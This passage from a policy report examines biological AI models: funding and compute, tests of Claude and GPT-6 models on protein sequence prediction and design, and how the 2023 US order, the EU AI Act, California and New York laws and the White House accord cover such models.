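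UW Medicine says that the cloud company CoreWeave provides the chips and that the institute will share the resulting models, software and data openly. The first releases from the grant should appear between late 2026 and early 2027. The compute was critical to developing RFD4-Proteina, and Baker called the grant "transformational", according to Stiffler.

Other donors pay for people and data. Funders of the institute's work on RFD4-Proteina included the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. In September 2026, UW Medicine's *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature's design rules* (2026) announced $95 million for the university, the Allen Institute and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center to jointly develop AI models for biology. However, support on this scale tends to go to famous institutions, such as one led by a Nobel laureate, and most of the universities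 in Epoch AI's census probably can't attract it.

Public programs spread access to compute more widely, at least in principle. The National AI Research Resource began with 35 projects, which ranged well beyond biology.

The largest effort concerns data. In October 2026, Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced $1.8 billion for the Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to create open data for models that predict how cells respond to drugs and other changes. The announced contributions are:

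| Contributor | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for measurement technology, $100 million for outside research |
| US Department of Energy | more than $500 million over five years | cell research, measurement and computing |
| National Institutes of Health | more than $500 million | datasets and other resources from earlier federal spending |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | technology and datasets |

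The NIH share is money the government has already spent, so new commitments come to about $1.3 billion, which is still a lot for open data. But the initiative focuses on cells, and it may do little to replace drug companies' private measurements of particular proteins and molecules.

Open data also helps companies. Isomorphic is paying toward the initiative while keeping IsoDDE private, and will be able to combine the public data with its own. A small lab will have the same public data but less compute and no private collection. The initiative should therefore let more groups build good models, but it may not close the gap with the best-funded company.

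The Department of Energy's share comes through the Genesis Mission, a federal program that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science. It offers researchers government supercomputers, automated laboratories and advanced microscopes, but NTI notes that the order requires "uniform and stringent" controls on data access for collaborators outside the federal government. Biohub promises an open resource, and it is not yet clear how the department will apply those controls to data it produces for the initiative.

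### Concentration and diffusion together

Companies may become the only ones able to afford the largest biological training runs, depending on how fast training compute grows. At the October 2026 price and 40% utilization, renting chips for a run the size of Evo 2's would cost about $4.2 million. The following projections assume that the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 1.3 a year from then. If the compute used in the largest biological runs grows 3.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for protein language models, a record run would cost about $97 million after three years. If it grows 1.6-fold a year, roughly the pace of the records from July 2023 to March 2026, the run would cost about $8 million.

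A foundation or a nonprofit such as Biohub could pay for an $8 million training run without much trouble. A $97 million run would cost more than the entire $95 million that the three Seattle institutions received, so it would probably require a large company, a government or an exceptionally rich donor.

In either case, older capabilities can spread at the same time. If the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 1.3 each year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 each year, a university lab could afford the capability that takes 1e24 FLOP today in 3.4 years. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 3.7 times a year, it would by then be more than 80 times what it is now, so the lab would be much further behind the frontier despite being far more capable than before.

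*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) argues that an embargo before release can give independent experts time to look for unusual hazards. How long that window lasts depends heavily on the developer. Anyone could download Evo 2 once Arc published its weights, so compute costs no longer limited its spread. IsoDDE will spread much more slowly, because outsiders would have to reproduce it without Isomorphic's data.

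## What tests of general-purpose AI models show about biology

For some work, general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT could spare developers the cost of training or adapting a biological model. A few companies train these general-purpose models, using roughly a hundred times as much compute as the largest biological training runs. If the models learn biology during this training, the runs that matter most for biology are already in industry, even if dedicated biological models stay small.

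Tests from late 2026 partly support this idea. Anthropic's newest Claude model predicts obscure protein sequences better than several dedicated protein language models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models have designed proteins that bind to their targets in the laboratory. But both companies' models still relied on specialized models to design new binding proteins.

### Tu's test on little-studied proteins

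It is hard to tell whether a chatbot has learned from protein databases or only from what people write about proteins. Most leading models can reproduce the sequence of GFP, a fluorescent protein, but they could have learned it from the many papers that include it. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) therefore uses proteins that almost nobody writes about. Its test set has 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), drawn from 167 families. Each family has no known function or structure and is the subject of at most three papers.

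Tu cut each protein at five points, gave the model the part before each cut and asked for the next ten amino acids, but scored only the first. Tu then repeated the test on a shuffled copy of each protein, which has the same amino acids in random order. A model that only guesses common amino acids should do equally well on both, so the difference measures what it has learned about the order. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was right 34.9% of the time on real proteins and 7.5% on shuffled ones, a difference of 27.4 percentage points.

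| Model | Type | Gain on real over shuffled proteins (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | general-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | general-purpose | 14.9 |
| ESMC (600M) | protein language model | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | general-purpose | 8.9 |
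| ESM-2 (650M) | protein language model | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best GPT model | general-purpose | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.8, the best open-weight general model | general-purpose | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the better of two Gemini models | general-purpose | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | general-purpose | 0.9 |

The ability appeared suddenly between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That suggests a change in Anthropic's training data, since a general rise in ability should have shown up in GPT and Gemini too. Those models and the seven open-weight ones scored near zero even when Tu had them continue the raw text of a protein file, without chat instructions that might interfere.

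The comparison puts the protein language models ESM-2 and ESMC at a disadvantage, because they learned to fill gaps using the amino acids on both sides but were given only those on the left. ESM-2's gain rises from 7.0 to 34.6 points when it is given both sides. Fable 5.2 still scored higher with less context, which is impressive, but that version of ESM-2 has only 650 million parameters and dates from 2022.

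Tu also couldn't test the largest ProGen3 model. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained that model, which has 46 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens, but the largest public version has 3 billion parameters. The ESMC model in the comparison is a tenth the size of the largest ESMC model. Fable 5.2 beat good open models, but it is unclear how it would compare with the best dedicated ones.

### How Claude could have learned the sequences

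If Claude learned from a sequence database, it should do better on protein families with more sequences in that database. Tu added 90 smaller families, of 20 to 300 proteins each, and found this pattern in the latest Claude models, as in protein language models. The Claude models also succeeded on families with no papers at all, so they can't have learned those proteins from the scientific literature.

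GPT and Gemini failed when given the same proteins. Large families might be easier for some other reason, such as having changed less during evolution, but that wouldn't explain this failure.

Shuffling does not rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized a protein would also do well on the real copy and badly on the shuffled one. Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, therefore tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. None shared half or more of its amino acids with an earlier known relative. The latest Claude models could still predict these proteins, so the models must have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins. The sample is small, though, and the training data may have included more distant relatives.

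Toolome's *LLM-bioseq-probe* lists the test sets, the code and all the models' replies as public, so others can check the work. The material covers 6,680 questions in the main test. Губайловский's *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* reports that Tu works at the Californian company Phylo and that other researchers soon found Claude could handle one of the key stages of structure prediction.

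The scores say very little about how much protein data or compute Anthropic used. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and 1% of those tokens are amino acids. By the short formula, the protein part of the training takes

6 × 1e12 × 1e11 = 6e23 FLOP

This equals the compute for the whole training run of xTrimoPGLM-100B. With 100 billion parameters and 20 billion amino acids, the estimate would be 1.2e22 FLOP, one-fiftieth as much. Tu's test can't distinguish between these cases. Comparing Claude with ProGen3 can't establish the compute either, because a general-purpose model may use its parameters differently and may also benefit from text about proteins. This uncertainty is a practical problem when a law sets a compute threshold for biological data.

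A model that is better at predicting the next amino acid is also not necessarily more useful to a biologist. Larger protein language models have improved at this prediction while getting worse at ranking mutations, and Claude could have the same weakness.

### OpenAI's protein design study

OpenAI tested protein design, which is closer to what drug developers want. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, reports that the models can design proteins "using only reasoning and code" (quoted in らぼまる, *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表*, 2026).

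One target was IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how a new protein might attach to the receptor, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would make this possible. A user can also give instructions in plain language, such as how many helices the protein should have. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes the procedure and the laboratory tests, which the protein company Onava carried out:

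| Task | GPT-6.2's part | Tested | Bound to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small binding proteins | three-dimensional shapes | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | amino-acid sequences | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | amino-acid sequences | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The task in the first row is the hardest, because the model had to invent a protein instead of altering one that already worked. Specialized models did much of the work on this task, supplying amino-acid sequences for the protein shapes GPT-6.2 produced and choosing which candidates to test. 凤凰网 argues that OpenAI's claim to need no specialized models therefore holds only for the first half of the process.

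All five targets had at least one success, but the number varied by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA.

The original RFdiffusion study in 2023 reported a higher success rate, 19% across five targets. OpenAI acknowledges this but points out that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen candidates and what they count as binding. The two studies also shared only three targets, IL-7Rα, PD-L1 and TrkA, and more than half of GPT-6.2's successes were on IL-17A, which the RFdiffusion study did not test. The laboratory results don't establish that RFdiffusion is nearly twice as good, and they certainly don't show that GPT-6.2 is better.

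OpenAI's models looked stronger in computer tests:

| Computer test | OpenAI's result | Specialized model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

An unreleased OpenAI research model achieved the 43.7%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on its three-dimensional designs. RFdiffusion also has successors, including RFD4-Proteina, so a model that beats the original may not beat the best specialized model. OpenAI also warns that memorization may have affected some of the benchmarks. This seems a particular concern for fitting molecules into proteins, where many of the correct answers are in published structures.

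### Learning from sequences and reasoning with code

Claude and GPT-6 seem to have gained their abilities in different ways. Claude's scores in Tu's test suggest that it was trained on large numbers of sequences, much like a protein language model. GPT-6 Astra scored only 2.9 points on the same test, and GPT-6.2 Astra 1.1, so training on sequences in bulk probably doesn't explain OpenAI's design results. OpenAI's models probably rely on what people have written about physics, chemistry and proteins, and on their ability to turn that into code.

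Tu's test would miss this second kind of ability, because Tu set thinking to its lowest level. Tu also mentions a test in which GPT-6 Astra ranked variants of one human protein, SOD1, as well as ESM-2 did. A model that scores low on predicting obscure sequences can still be useful for protein work.

It is harder to say how much of the second route is reasoning. OpenAI's targets include VEGF-A, PD-L1 and IL-17A, which drug companies have studied for years, and the model may have remembered useful details about how other proteins attach to them. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's structure as a human expert would, while monitoring its reasoning for signs of memorization. He attributes the success of such models to recall. His test was of folding, with a different company's model, so it doesn't settle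 how GPT-6 designs proteins. Success on obscure targets in a repeat of OpenAI's experiment would be much more convincing evidence of reasoning.

To limit a model's biological abilities, a company can leave protein databases out of its training data, which should weaken the ability that Tu measured. It can't so easily remove the knowledge of physics, chemistry and programming that OpenAI's models appear to use, because customers want that knowledge for other work.

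OpenAI has also trained on sequences, but in a separate model. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes OpenAI's GPT-4b micro, a specialized protein model, and reports that the performance of smaller versions predicted that of the larger one. OpenAI could presumably add similar data to its main models, which would combine the two routes.

Organisations other than large AI companies are also building models that combine proteins with language. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University that handles words and amino acids in the same way. In November, the start-up SimpleX launched Tetra-1, a language model that generates protein structures as part of its reasoning. It outperformed AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and Claude Opus 5.5 on public tests, according to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026). Smaller developers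 can therefore try the same approach, but without the general abilities that come from a frontier training run.

### Claude as a user of specialized models

General-purpose models can also run specialized biological models. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reported that Claude had designed proteins to bind 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Depending on the setup, 22–35% of the designs bound, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical.

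These rates are better than GPT-6.2's, but they measure something different. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude was operating RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and other specialized models that protein designers already use. Anthropic's prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of advice on which tools to use, how to filter the results and what could go wrong, so much of the expertise came from the people who wrote it.

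Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, Biohub's open structure predictor. The prompt told Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2, which was only a few months old and not yet widely used. Wilke draws on an analysis by the protein designer Brandon Frenz, who also found that Claude had wasted a lot of compute. If this explanation is right, a company's best-known demonstration succeeded mainly because of a nonprofit's specialized model. Running the same procedure with and without ESMFold2 would show how much the model contributed.

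Horsman estimates that the computing used 12,500 H100-hours, which would cost about $34,000 at the October 2026 rental price, and that the laboratory tests probably cost more than $100,000. The total would be a significant expense for most academic labs, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

General-purpose models can also improve specialized ones. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that, in under four weeks, one of the company's internal models had made more than 30 open-source biological models run about four times faster on average. Anthropic released the optimized code, so universities can use it too. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein design workflows. In these cases,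 the company's model adds to the value of specialized models by making them easier to use or rebuild.

### GPT-Rosalind and restricted products

OpenAI has also turned this kind of ability into a product for biologists. GPT-Rosalind, released on 16 April 2026, is the company's first frontier model built for a single field, and it covers biology, drug discovery and medical research. A companion plugin connects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

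Only approved customers can use GPT-Rosalind. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific and the nonprofit Allen Institute. NTI warns that products like this concentrate advanced biological abilities behind company-controlled access programs. Outsiders without access will also find it difficult to compare GPT-Rosalind with open models.

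GPT-Rosalind's known advantage over a general-purpose model is modest. It beat GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a set of biology research tests. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that improved on its predecessor in bioinformatics and genetics, so a specialized version may stay ahead only briefly.

Anthropic restricts access without training a separate biology model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology safeguards. Biomedical organizations can apply to use Mythos. Mythos is a biological product because of who may use it and for what, which a database that counts models by their training would not record.

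### Whether they can replace specialized models

Structure prediction is the clearest case where general-purpose models still fall short. OpenAI says its models remain behind specialized ones at predicting a whole protein's structure. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without the databases.

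The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. This is a serious weakness for design work, where a researcher may generate thousands of candidates but can test only a few hundred. ESMFold2's confidence scores, by contrast, help identify its better predictions. That helps explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic used specialized models to screen candidates.

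Claude Fable 5.2 can already replace the open models that Tu tested for one task, predicting the next amino acid in a sequence. General-purpose models can also do some steps of protein design and coordinate the others, so a scientist without much training in the field can attempt work that used to need a specialist. But general-purpose models can't yet design proteins as well without help from specialized models, and several of the best specialized models come from universities and nonprofits.

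A fairer comparison would give GPT-6.2 and a current specialized model such as RFD4-Proteina the same targets, screening and definition of binding. Anthropic and the testing company Adaptyv Bio have announced a design competition with laboratory tests of more than 5,000 proteins, which could provide some evidence for such a comparison if entrants use different kinds of models.

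## Which models existing rules and bills cover

None of the main US and EU rules in force in December 2026 sets a compute threshold specifically for biological models. The US government introduced one in October 2023, at 1e23 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. The remaining rules mostly concern general-purpose models. They apply to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models can now do protein work, but largely do not cover dedicated biological models such as Evo 2 and ESMC.

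### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 1e26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 1e23. The general threshold alone would have covered no biological model of the time, since the largest had used about 6e23 FLOP.

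Developers above either threshold had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for dangerous abilities and other flaws, and what they had done in response

Until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons. But developers did not need permission to release a model. Halstead points out that no US regulation required developers of biological tools to assess the risks or hold back a tool that seemed too dangerous.

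The order also required reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of 1e20 operations per second. This requirement would have done little to identify developers of biological models. The 2,048 chips that trained Evo 2 had a combined peak of about 2e18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a fiftieth of the limit. The cluster rule suited the general threshold of 1e26 operations much better than the biological threshold of 1e23, because a cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% utilization, would need 29 days to reach the general threshold but only 42 minutes to reach the biological one.

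### Which models the order caught

In January 2024, Epoch AI found that xTrimoPGLM-100B was well above the biological threshold and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Halstead later counted three models above 1e23 FLOP: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica-120B. Epoch AI thinks the lower biological threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica because biological data made up less than half of its training data.

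xTrimoPGLM-100B is the usual example of a model above the threshold, but its developers probably never had to report it. They were a Chinese university and a Chinese company. A draft rule that the Commerce Department published in the Federal Register (2024) applied only to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and people located in the United States.

ESM3 is a much clearer case, since an American company trained its largest version with about 1.1e24 FLOP. The largest ESMC also passed the threshold, at 2.4e23 FLOP, shortly before the revocation. Its size, 6 billion parameters, probably would not have exempted it from reporting. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, but the interim thresholds applied to "any model" with enough training compute.

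Arc Institute announced Evo 2 a month after the revocation. Because training took several months and the order covered training in progress, Arc may well have been above the threshold while the order was still in force. The order's reporting duty applied to "companies", but the draft rule defined the term to include universities and research centers, so the draft would not have exempted Arc for being a nonprofit.

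The draft rule left biological models to "a separate survey". It would have required companies to notify the government each quarter of training runs above 1e26 operations, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule's thresholds to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all large technology firms.

The Commerce Department had already sent a mandatory survey to some AI companies in January 2024. It promised to keep the responses confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer of biological models reported.

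The draft specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations, which matches the short formula for training compute. Counting this as one operation would have roughly halved the estimates and put some models below the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order, including its biological threshold, on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

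### The gap left by "primarily"

The lower threshold depended on the share of a model's data that was biological, and Epoch AI noted that this left a large gap. In its example, a general-purpose model trained with 1e25 FLOP on about 10 trillion tokens could include every known protein sequence, about 1.4 trillion tokens, and still have only 14% biological data. The lower threshold would not apply because the data were mostly text, and the model would not reach the general threshold because it used only a tenth of the necessary compute.

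The short formula gives an idea of how much biological training could go unreported. For a model of a given size, compute is proportional to tokens, so the protein part of this run would take

0.14 × 1e25 = 1.4e24 FLOP

That is 14 times the biological threshold and more compute than was used to train ESM3. A developer who trained the same network on the proteins alone would have had to report it. Adding 8.6 trillion tokens of text to the training data would have removed this requirement, even though the model would have been trained on just as many proteins.

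Much less text would also have worked. xTrimoPGLM-100B trained on 1 trillion amino acids, so slightly more than 1 trillion tokens of text would have made its data mostly non-biological. Training on that text would take another 6e23 FLOP, which would cost about $1.2 million in chip rental at October 2026 prices. I doubt anyone would spend that to avoid paperwork, but developers of general-purpose models add text anyway.

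The order did not define "primarily" either. Suppose a developer trains a model once on 8.6 trillion tokens of text and seven times on the 1.4 trillion protein tokens. Proteins then make up 14% of the distinct data but 53% of the tokens the model processes. The developer could reasonably cite the 14% to argue that the model is not primarily biological, and a regulator could reasonably cite the 53% to disagree.

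Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama-molinst-protein-7b, whose developers trained a general language model further on instructions about proteins. Text still made up most of the model's training.

A better rule might count only the compute a developer spends on biological data, whatever other data the model is trained on. Epoch AI's example would then count as 1.4e24 FLOP and clearly exceed the threshold. Developers could calculate this figure from their own records, though outsiders would find it hard to check.

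The gap matters less for the largest general-purpose models. They use about 2e26 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much compute as the largest biological models, so the general threshold would have covered them. The gap would matter more for smaller models that combine proteins with language, such as AMix-2.

### The generality test in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their uses and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and it has no category for biological models. The law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

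A model counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 1e23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The EU threshold is the same as the one in the 2023 US order, but the US applied it specifically to biological models, while the EU uses it as a rough way to identify general-purpose models. The Commission first proposed 1e22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission treats the final figure as a guide, so a narrow model above it can be exempt and a versatile model below it can be covered.

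Evo 2 was trained with more than enough compute to count as a general-purpose model, but it generates DNA, which is not language in the ordinary sense. Weil's *are you a gpai model provider* gives two of the Commission's examples of narrow models, one that transcribes speech and one that models weather, both trained with 1e24 FLOP. Evo 2 seems closer to the weather model than to a chatbot, so it is probably outside the rules for general-purpose models.

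Some doubt remains because Evo 2 and ESMC can support many different biological tasks, and the law does not specify how different tasks must be to count as a "wide range". Before the Commission issued its guidance, Halstead thought it unclear whether the definition could apply to biological tools, and noted that even versatile ones do far fewer kinds of work than GPT-4. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues for including at least one of them. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

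Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption should apply to most university tools, but it is less certain to apply to a model that companies also use to develop drugs.

Biological tools are also unlikely to count as "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the Act that depends on a system's intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Developers don't release protein models with the stated purpose of making weapons, and weapons are not among the listed uses. Halstead writes that the Commission can't add a new area of risk without a change in the law.

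### What EU coverage would require

Even if the rules covered a biological model, its developer might not have to address biosecurity. The basic duties for general-purpose models concern technical documentation, information for other developers, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide most of the documentation. If Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, Arc would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Because Arc released the model before August 2025, it would have until August 2027 to comply.

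The EU AI Act requires developers to address biological risk only when a model has "systemic risk", meaning risk that could seriously affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this for general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. They can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties still apply unless the Commission agrees.

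The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 1e25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This is the most plausible way to bring a model such as ESM3 under the stricter rules. The Commission would first have to decide that the model is general-purpose, and then whether outstanding ability in biology alone is enough.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce biological risks, but gives them a lot of freedom in how they do it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that differences in methods and reporting make companies' evaluations hard to compare. It also finds that companies pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programs, which include those for GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos.

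In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that keeping a model private doesn't automatically exempt it. The Commission treats a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service for others. A drug company that uses a model to design molecules for clients could meet that condition, but a model that only designs molecules probably wouldn't count as general-purpose.

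The rule on modified models leaves another gap. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company downloads an open general-purpose model trained with 1e25 FLOP and trains it further on every known protein. By the short formula, each pass takes 1.4e24 FLOP, or 14% of the original compute, so two passes would stay under the threshold and a third would exceed it. In those two passes, the company could use more than four times the training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B without taking on a developer's duties.

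The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 1e26 operations, a count that includes any later fine-tuning. The model must also be trained on a broad dataset, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. The law sets no lower threshold for biological models.

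Anyone who deploys such a model must publish basic information about it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. If these companies assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, they must send summaries of the assessments to the state, so this law can apply to a model before its release.

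Evo 2 used about one forty-fifth of California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $190 million at the October 2026 price, more than most biological developers can afford. Even a DNA model that reached the threshold could fall outside the law if its output were not general enough. If the law did apply, a nonprofit without much revenue would have only the lighter duties.

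New York's RAISE Act will add little coverage of biological models because it uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's more closely. It takes effect in January 2027.

### Voluntary federal measures

The federal government now relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models" for early government review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses.

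It is hard to tell whether any biological model could fall into that category. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on 9 September, complained that the review framework was still confidential. Unless the government publishes the criteria, a developer such as Arc can't check whether its models belong in the program.

On 29 September the White House announced a separate accord signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. "Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

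Under the accord, each company should monitor its frontier models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and give an independent board committee oversight of the process. The controls should address biosecurity during training and deployment. But Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no legal duties and that Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

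The accord's coverage depends mainly on who signed it. Arc, Biohub, the Institute for Protein Design and Basecamp Research are not signatories. Nvidia signed and could apply the same controls to Evo 2, which it distributes, or to RFD4-Proteina, which it developed with the institute. But the accord concerns frontier models, and Nvidia could argue that neither model qualifies. It is also unclear whether Google's signature covers Isomorphic Labs, a separate company under the same parent.

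### Bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

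A law that relied only on a training-compute threshold of 1e26 FLOP would exclude every published biological model whose training compute is known. To cover those models, it would need a separate test for biological data, or a regulator with the power to designate models case by case.

Some of the proposed duties would also be a poor fit. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If the act had covered Evo 2, Arc would have needed approval to publish the model's weights, a far greater burden than the reports the 2023 order required. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That may be practical for a handful of large firms but would be much harder across hundreds of university groups.

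### Coverage of five kinds of model

The next table applies the rules to five cases. The university tool is a small protein-design model trained with less than 1e22 FLOP. The unreleased model was trained by a US drug company with 5e24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences. The general-purpose model comes from a large AI company that signed the accord, and protein sequences are a small part of its 2e26 FLOP training run. The first column shows what the 2023 order would cover if it were still in force.

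| Model | 2023 US order (revoked) | EU AI Act | California and New York | White House accord (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Covered: 2.2e24 FLOP, all on DNA | Unclear, probably not: versatile within biology, but generates no language | Not covered: below 1e26 FLOP | Not covered: Arc did not sign |
| ESMC (6B) | Covered: 2.4e23 FLOP, all on proteins | Unclear, probably not: many biological uses, but generates no language | Not covered: below 1e26 FLOP | Not covered: Biohub did not sign |
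| Small university design tool | Not covered: below 1e23 FLOP | Not covered: too narrow, and probably exempt as research | Not covered: below 1e26 FLOP | Not covered: the university did not sign |
| Unreleased company model | Covered: the duty began before release | Unclear, probably not: privacy is no exemption, but the model may be too narrow | Not covered: below 1e26 FLOP | Unclear: depends on whether the company signed and what counts as frontier |
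| General-purpose model trained on proteins | Covered: above 1e26 FLOP | Covered: general-purpose, and above 1e25 FLOP | Covered in California; New York follows in January 2027 | Covered: its developer signed |

Current law clearly covers only the general-purpose model, and would cover it even if its developer had removed every protein sequence from the training data. If training had used 1e25 FLOP, as in Epoch AI's example, the model would fall outside the state laws and be right at the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

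The revoked order would have covered four of the five cases, missing only the small university tool.

### How fixed thresholds age

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold catches more models. The time until the largest biological model passes a given threshold is

years = log(threshold / current record) / log(yearly growth)

Evo 2 has the record for training compute among biological AI models, at about 2.2e24 FLOP in February 2025. The table uses three yearly growth rates, which are the 2.3-fold growth between xTrimoPGLM-100B and Evo 2, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 3.7-fold for protein language models, and its older estimate of about 9-fold.

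| Growth per year | Years to 1e25 FLOP | Date | Years to 1e26 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 1.8 | December 2026 | 4.6 | September 2029 |
| 3.7 times | 1.2 | April 2026 | 2.9 | January 2028 |
| 9 times | 0.7 | October 2025 | 1.7 | November 2026 |

At either of the two faster rates, a biological model should already have passed 1e25 FLOP, but no published model with a known compute figure has. If the record is still 2.2e24 FLOP and growth resumes only now, the projected dates become nearly two years later. Biological models would then reach 1e25 FLOP in 2027 or 2028, and 1e26 between 2028 and 2031.

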